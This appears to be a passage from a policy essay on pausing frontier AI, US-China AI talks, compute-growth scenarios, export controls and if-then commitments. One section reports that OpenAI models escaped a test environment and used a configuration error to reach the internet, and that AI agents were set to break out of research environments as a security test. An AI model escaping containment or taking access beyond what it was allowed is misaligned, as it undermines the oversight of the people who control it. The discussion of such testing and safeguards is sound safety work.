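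Gan's estimates of the benefits depend on whether the first country to finish the race also ends the danger from the other's AI. If it does, for instance by intervening to stop that AI, a joint two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country's development continues and stays dangerous, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 79%.

### The pauses of 2026

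The year's debate began in July, when 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to buy time but didn't call for a pause.

OpenAI then paused twice. In August, it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a further reason: early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most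 capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed. This is a small example of safety work accumulating during a pause. Some security concerns remained, however. METR and Redwood Research later described further weaknesses from an earlier review, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

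In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also won't use a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after training it.

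These pauses are too short to create much of an overhang. If compute doubles every six months, it grows 4% in 11 days and 17% in six weeks. They are also too short to improve safety much by themselves. At Gan's assumed rate, six weeks of normal safety research would lower the danger of later models by about 11%, although Anthropic is also moving staff into that work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once AI can improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach extreme capability. The waits would then add up to 12 weeks.

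### Proposals for a legal speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to require such limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Instead of capping compute, he would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't specify the thresholds.

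A capability threshold works whether a gain came from chips or from methods, but chips keep accumulating while a company waits for approval. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a threshold based on perplexity, which is closely related to loss and measures how well a model predicts text. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports that he conceded reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, so developers could keep advancing without crossing the threshold.

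Gan's simulations suggest that a waiting period in only one country could raise the global risk of catastrophe. One simulated rule makes researchers use an older model for their work, much as Amodei's rule would. When Gan ignores the follower, the rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. When the follower is racing, the rule raises the global chance from 80% to 87%, because it slows the leader most near the end, when both countries have very dangerous systems. The exact figures mean little, but the result is a reason to check any domestic rule against what rivals would do. Amodei would combine his rules with tighter limits on China's access to chips and data centres. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving what it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months.

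Other critics reject the slowdown itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that the regulator would be the weak point. Le Pogam says that Amodei explains how to align AI but not how to align the officials who could switch it off, and that rules only rich companies can afford would protect those companies from competition. The complaint about competition is weaker against rules that exempt small developers, as Amodei's would, but the complaint about officials applies to any regulator that can stop a training run. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and President Trump's resistance as further obstacles.

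### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but the talks cover much less than a pause. In September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share practices for testing models before release and alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

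The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Trump has said he opposes any rules that would "control or stifle" the technology. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic".

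None of the announced terms limits training, chips or research, or provides for the inspections that Gan's agreement needs. An incident channel could still become part of such an agreement. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Gan's table is consistent with this view, since closer rivals have less time to respond to cheating.

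The United States is also trying to widen the gap. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Gan's model, a wider gap would give an agreement more time. It could also make China less willing to sign one, if Chinese leaders expect a pause to keep them in second place.

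### If progress depends on compute, or on methods

If capability gains come mostly from compute, a pause can delay them for a long time, provided that it limits the stock of chips. If training runs stopped while the stock kept growing, the gains would be postponed but would then arrive quickly once training resumed. A cap on chips would preserve nearly all of the delay, and inspectors could check it by counting chips and auditing a limited number of large data centres. A rival with few chips would also find it hard to overtake a leader that had paused.

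If gains come mostly from methods, neither a halt to large runs nor a cap on chips would stop them. A halt might even speed up the search for better methods at first, by freeing chips for experiments. An agreement would have to limit research itself, including research done with AI. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because small experiments look much like ordinary computing and ideas can't be physically inspected. Waiting periods for internal models would matter more than compute caps. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei also proposes, would be more likely to notice a violation than inspectors who count chips.

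The evidence on methods falls between these cases. Some of the best methods depend on scale, so halting large runs and capping chips would probably slow progress on methods too. It would slow improvements in training data, distillation and more efficient ways to run existing models much less. Developers behind the frontier could keep using these to catch up, and a pause on only the largest training runs would not prevent that.

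## Planning when the course of compute growth is uncertain

Pauses and chip controls work best if capability depends mainly on compute. It is still unclear how much it does, and whether training compute will keep growing quickly until 2030. Governments have to hire staff, write laws and set budgets anyway, so they need to know which of these decisions depend on the answers.

### Three courses for compute

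If compute growth continues, capability probably keeps growing with it. If chips, power or money run short before 2030 and compute growth slows, capability growth could slow too, but better methods and data could instead keep capability rising at about its recent rate.

Official planners usually sort futures by capability instead of compute. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of 2030 for British officials. In two of them, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028, partly because compute runs short. In another two, progress continues, and in the last it takes off. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out in full the OECD's four paths, which are also sorted by capability. Neither set includes probabilities.

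Officials who plan this way don't have to agree on a forecast. They take a policy, ask how it would fare in each future, and change the parts that work in only one. This requires almost no assumption about whether growth lasts, but the choice of futures matters. Even the slowest British scenarios have AI well ahead of today's, so testing a plan only on those wouldn't show how it would fare in a true stall.

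Scenarios can also go out of date quickly. In their slower path, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling of task length would take 30% longer than the last. On that path, AI completes two-day software tasks in mid-2030, compared with 24-day tasks if progress continues. Leading models reportedly already complete tasks about a working week long, or roughly 40 hours. Two days could mean 16 working hours or 48 hours round the clock, so models have reached or nearly reached the slower path's 2030 figure more than three years early.

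Neither set separates capability growth due to compute from growth due to better methods. A government that tracked only compute could miss the gains from better methods, conclude that progress had slowed, and cut its preparations while capability was still rising.

### The same measures on each course

The table shows what five common measures would do on each course.

| Measure | Compute growth continues | Compute and capability slow | Compute slows, methods keep capability rising | Worth having on all three? |
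|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity in government | Tests each new generation from a few large developers | Tests new uses of existing models | Finds capable models that took little compute | Yes |
| Audits and incident reporting | Cover the largest developers and their internal models | Cover companies that use AI heavily | Cover smaller developers too | Yes |
| Chip export controls | Keep some rivals from the frontier | Limit how many copies rivals can run | Lose much of their effect | No |
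| Defences against misuse | Must be ready before new capabilities spread | Protect against existing models | Must be ready sooner, because more groups can train dangerous models | Yes |
| Help for workers | May have to expand quickly | Depends on how widely businesses adopt AI | May have to expand quickly | Yes, if it grows with job losses |

Evaluation, audits and defences are useful even after a slowdown because existing models remain available and people keep finding new ways to use them. The two British scenarios with slow progress, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, assume the same AI capability. Defences generally keep pace with attacks in Slow Burn, but attackers outpace defenders in Open Frontier, where open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones.

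In Slow Burn, job losses are mostly limited to junior and routine roles, while Open Frontier has considerable displacement even though its AI is equally capable. In "Transformation Economy", where progress continues, unemployment reaches recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new work. This suggests tying help for workers to job losses instead of AI capability. A scheme that expands when unemployment rises in exposed occupations would cost little in Slow Burn and would not need a new law each time conditions worsened.

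Export controls depend most on how compute grows. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that fully effective controls would make training about ten times as expensive by 2027 for a country limited to older chips. It also found that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance every eight to nine months. At that rate, better methods alone would offset a tenfold cost increase in 27 to 30 months, which fits CNAS's estimate that controls delay a given capability by two to three years. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, as in MIRI's study of how followers catch up, better methods would offset the increase in ten months.

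Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes "frontier targets" from "fixed-capability targets". Export controls can help with a frontier target, such as limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. They can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, which may eventually be enough for a fixed dangerous capability. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been very little agreement on what America's controls were for. Without a stated goal, it is hard to know what evidence should lead a government to tighten or drop the controls.

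### How much changes while an institution is built

Suppose an institution takes *L* months to build and the time horizon doubles every *d* months. When the institution opens, AI can complete tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as it could when work on the institution began.

| Time to build | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.8× |
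| 12 months | 2× | 3.3× | 8× |
| 24 months | 4× | 11× | 64× |
| 36 months | 8× | 35× | 512× |

If a government starts building a testing institute when the best models complete week-long tasks, the best models might complete tasks of 4, 11 or 64 weeks by the time it opens two years later. Its planners would have to choose staff and equipment without knowing which.

Building faster reduces both the change and the uncertainty about it. The figure in the fastest column is four times the figure in the slowest after 12 months, and 16 times after 24 months. A small team that starts work within a year therefore has a much better idea of what it will be testing than a large institute that opens after two years.

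The EU's AI Act, for example, entered into force on 1 August 2024, 24 months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. OpenAI released the full version of o1 four months into that period. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 14 months later, with a time horizon about 18 times as long as o1's. That already exceeds the 11-fold increase that a seven-month doubling time would produce over the full 24 months.

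The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before enforcement began. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added those rules during the negotiations. So the slow process let them respond to new technology, but only until they adopted the law.

Some of the delay comes from procedures that better technology doesn't shorten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. This may be why a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results.

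The calculation matters more for some institutions than for others. An office that collects incident reports can do much the same work whether AI can complete week-long tasks or year-long ones. Evaluators have a harder problem, since they need tasks that the newest models can't easily finish.

### The cost of each mistake

If a government prepares for continued growth and growth stops, it wastes public money and may prevent useful work. Failing to prepare for growth that continues allows harm that preparation would have reduced. Some of that harm may be permanent, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been released.

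CNAS stresses the second mistake, arguing that governments that wait for concrete harm will almost certainly regulate too late, because policymaking is slow and capabilities spread quickly.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against drastic precautions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies that don't directly cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Their example is encryption software. The American government restricted its export, proposed a way to read private messages, and investigated a programmer for releasing his code. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have kept some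 businesses from ever starting.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a testing team is cheap and easy to scale back, unlike a ban on open-weight models. In an example with invented numbers, a full programme costs 10 and prevents harm of 40 if growth continues. The government could instead build a core programme for 2 and decide after a year whether to spend the other 8. If growth continues, the delay allows harm of 4.

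| Plan | Total cost if growth continues | Total cost if growth stops | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Build everything now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build the core, then review | 14 | 2 | 8 |

Building the core first has the lowest expected loss if the chance of continued growth is between about 7% and 67%, so the government doesn't need a precise forecast. But if that chance is 50%, the plan loses its advantage when the delay causes more than 8 units of harm, as it might if capability grew very fast or the review came late.

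The example also assumes that preparation is worthless if growth stops. If the core prevented harm of just 2 from existing models, it would break even without further growth.

### Rules that change on a date or a condition

A review date limits how long either mistake can last. Governments could set the interval by the pace of capability gains instead of the calendar. Reviewing a rule each time the time horizon quadruples would mean a review every 24 months if the horizon doubles yearly, every 14 months if it doubles every seven months, and every eight months if it doubles every four. If reviews were five years apart, the horizon would grow to 32 times its length between them even at the slowest of these rates.

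A review does little good if changing the rule takes several more years. Delegated powers speed this up by letting an agency change technical details, such as a compute threshold, without a new law. The agency may still not use these powers, as the European Commission's slow progress on its own threshold suggests. A deadline for each decision would help. Lawmakers could also limit how far the agency may tighten a rule without their approval, which would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about unchecked executive power.

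A conditional commitment applies a rule only if a particular capability appears. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which the developer delays its work if those safeguards are not ready. In his example, the "tripwire" is the ability to guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get this help from it, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them.

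People who expect this capability soon and people who doubt it will ever arrive can agree on the same commitment, because the doubters expect it to require little more than testing. The commitment therefore doesn't depend on whether growth lasts, but it assumes that tests can detect the capability in time and that the developer still controls the model.

Detection is difficult because nobody can safely test whether novices could make and release a weapon with a model's help. Testers mostly use easier tasks, such as biology questions. A model that does worse on these than people without AI is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good score doesn't prove that it could. Karnofsky therefore recommends a safety buffer, with safeguards starting when tests suggest the capability is near.

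The buffer needs to cover the time it takes to build the safeguards. If that is eight months and the relevant ability doubles every four, work has to start when the ability is a quarter of the dangerous level. Measurement error could easily exceed this margin. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings. The time horizon is only a stand-in for dangerous abilities, but those are unlikely to be easier to measure.

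*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now because models have already met, or nearly met, conditions that people in 2020 might have set for a pause, such as apparently deceptive behaviour. This is a guess about promises that nobody made, so it doesn't show that a written commitment would have failed. But it does point to a real danger that people will get used to a capability as it approaches and decide that the condition was too strict. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Karnofsky allows for regulators to enforce commitments instead, which would make both problems less likely.

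### Adapting before a capability spreads

Conditional commitments can't govern a model after its weights are public. For dangers that will eventually spread, Toner recommends making the most of the "adaptation buffer", the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Governments could use it to help power companies improve their computer security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand disease monitoring, or stockpile protective equipment. An earlier forecast or a short delay before open release would lengthen the buffer.

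The forecast would usually have to provide most of the time needed to build a defence. If open-weight models are three months behind the frontier and a defence takes 24 months to build, work has to begin 21 months before a frontier model gains the capability. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the best models at that point can complete tasks only an eighth as long as they will when the capability arrives. If it doubles every four months, the fraction is about 1/38. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models are around 18 months behind, so the forecast would need to come only six months before a frontier model gains the capability.

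Kapoor and Narayanan would make resilience the main defence against catastrophic risks. Their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), also treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. They point out that automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, defenders became more secure by using them to fix software. Resilience also covers attacks that don't involve AI, and it doesn't fail everywhere at once if somebody discovers a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

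They acknowledge that the transition was painful. Early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly protected. Resilience also requires many agencies to work together, which they think the American government does badly. Restricting a few companies looks attractive partly because it is easier to do.

Kapoor and Narayanan assume more about the pace of change than Karnofsky does. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would give institutions time to adapt. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects don't show that later ones will be gradual. This objection has less force against the case for resilience to misuse, which depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers don't have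 to wait for companies to reorganise.

Toner assumes that capabilities will spread, but not that growth will slow. She admits that adaptation might fail if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than they are. Resilience is therefore most likely to be enough after a slowdown. If growth continues, governments need both resilience and close supervision of the leading developers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

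### Indicators that should change the plan

Governments need to track growth in compute and capability separately. If both slow down, they can review rules less often and move some evaluators from new models to existing ones. If only compute growth slows, they should extend their testing to smaller developers and expect export controls to become less effective.

The cut-offs in the table are judgements, and a government could reasonably choose others.

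| Indicator and recent value | Reading that should change the plan | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs: about fivefold growth a year since 2020, less certain recently | Under 2.5-fold for two years | Check whether capability has slowed before cutting anything |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index: up 14 points a year | Under 7 points for a year | Move some evaluators to existing models |
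| Doubling time of the time horizon: about 4 months | Over 12 months, or under 3 | Review rules less often, or more often |
| Lag of open-weight models: about 3 months in late 2025 | Over 12 months | Rely more on supervising the leaders, and use the extra time to build defences |
| Price of a given test score: falling about 5- to 13-fold a year | Falling less than twofold | Expect capabilities to spread more slowly |
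| Capital spending by the largest builders: up about 70% a year | Falls for several quarters | Prepare for slower compute growth about two years later |
| Serious incidents involving AI | Rise while capability is flat | Spend more on defences and on supervising users |
| Unemployment in exposed occupations | Rises well above that in similar jobs | Expand help for workers |

Capital spending gives the earliest warning because a large data centre takes about two years to build, and sites already under construction may still open after new orders fall. A new reporting duty can raise the number of reported incidents even if AI causes no more harm than before, so governments should compare only incident counts collected under the same rules.

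A government should not change its plan because of one disappointing model. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the best score in September 2026 was nine points wide, or nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate. The government should wait until several developers have fallen behind the trend or another measure also shows a slowdown.

Training compute is the hardest of these indicators for outsiders to measure. Governments that want confidential figures from developers would need to start collecting them before a slowdown so that they have a baseline for comparison.
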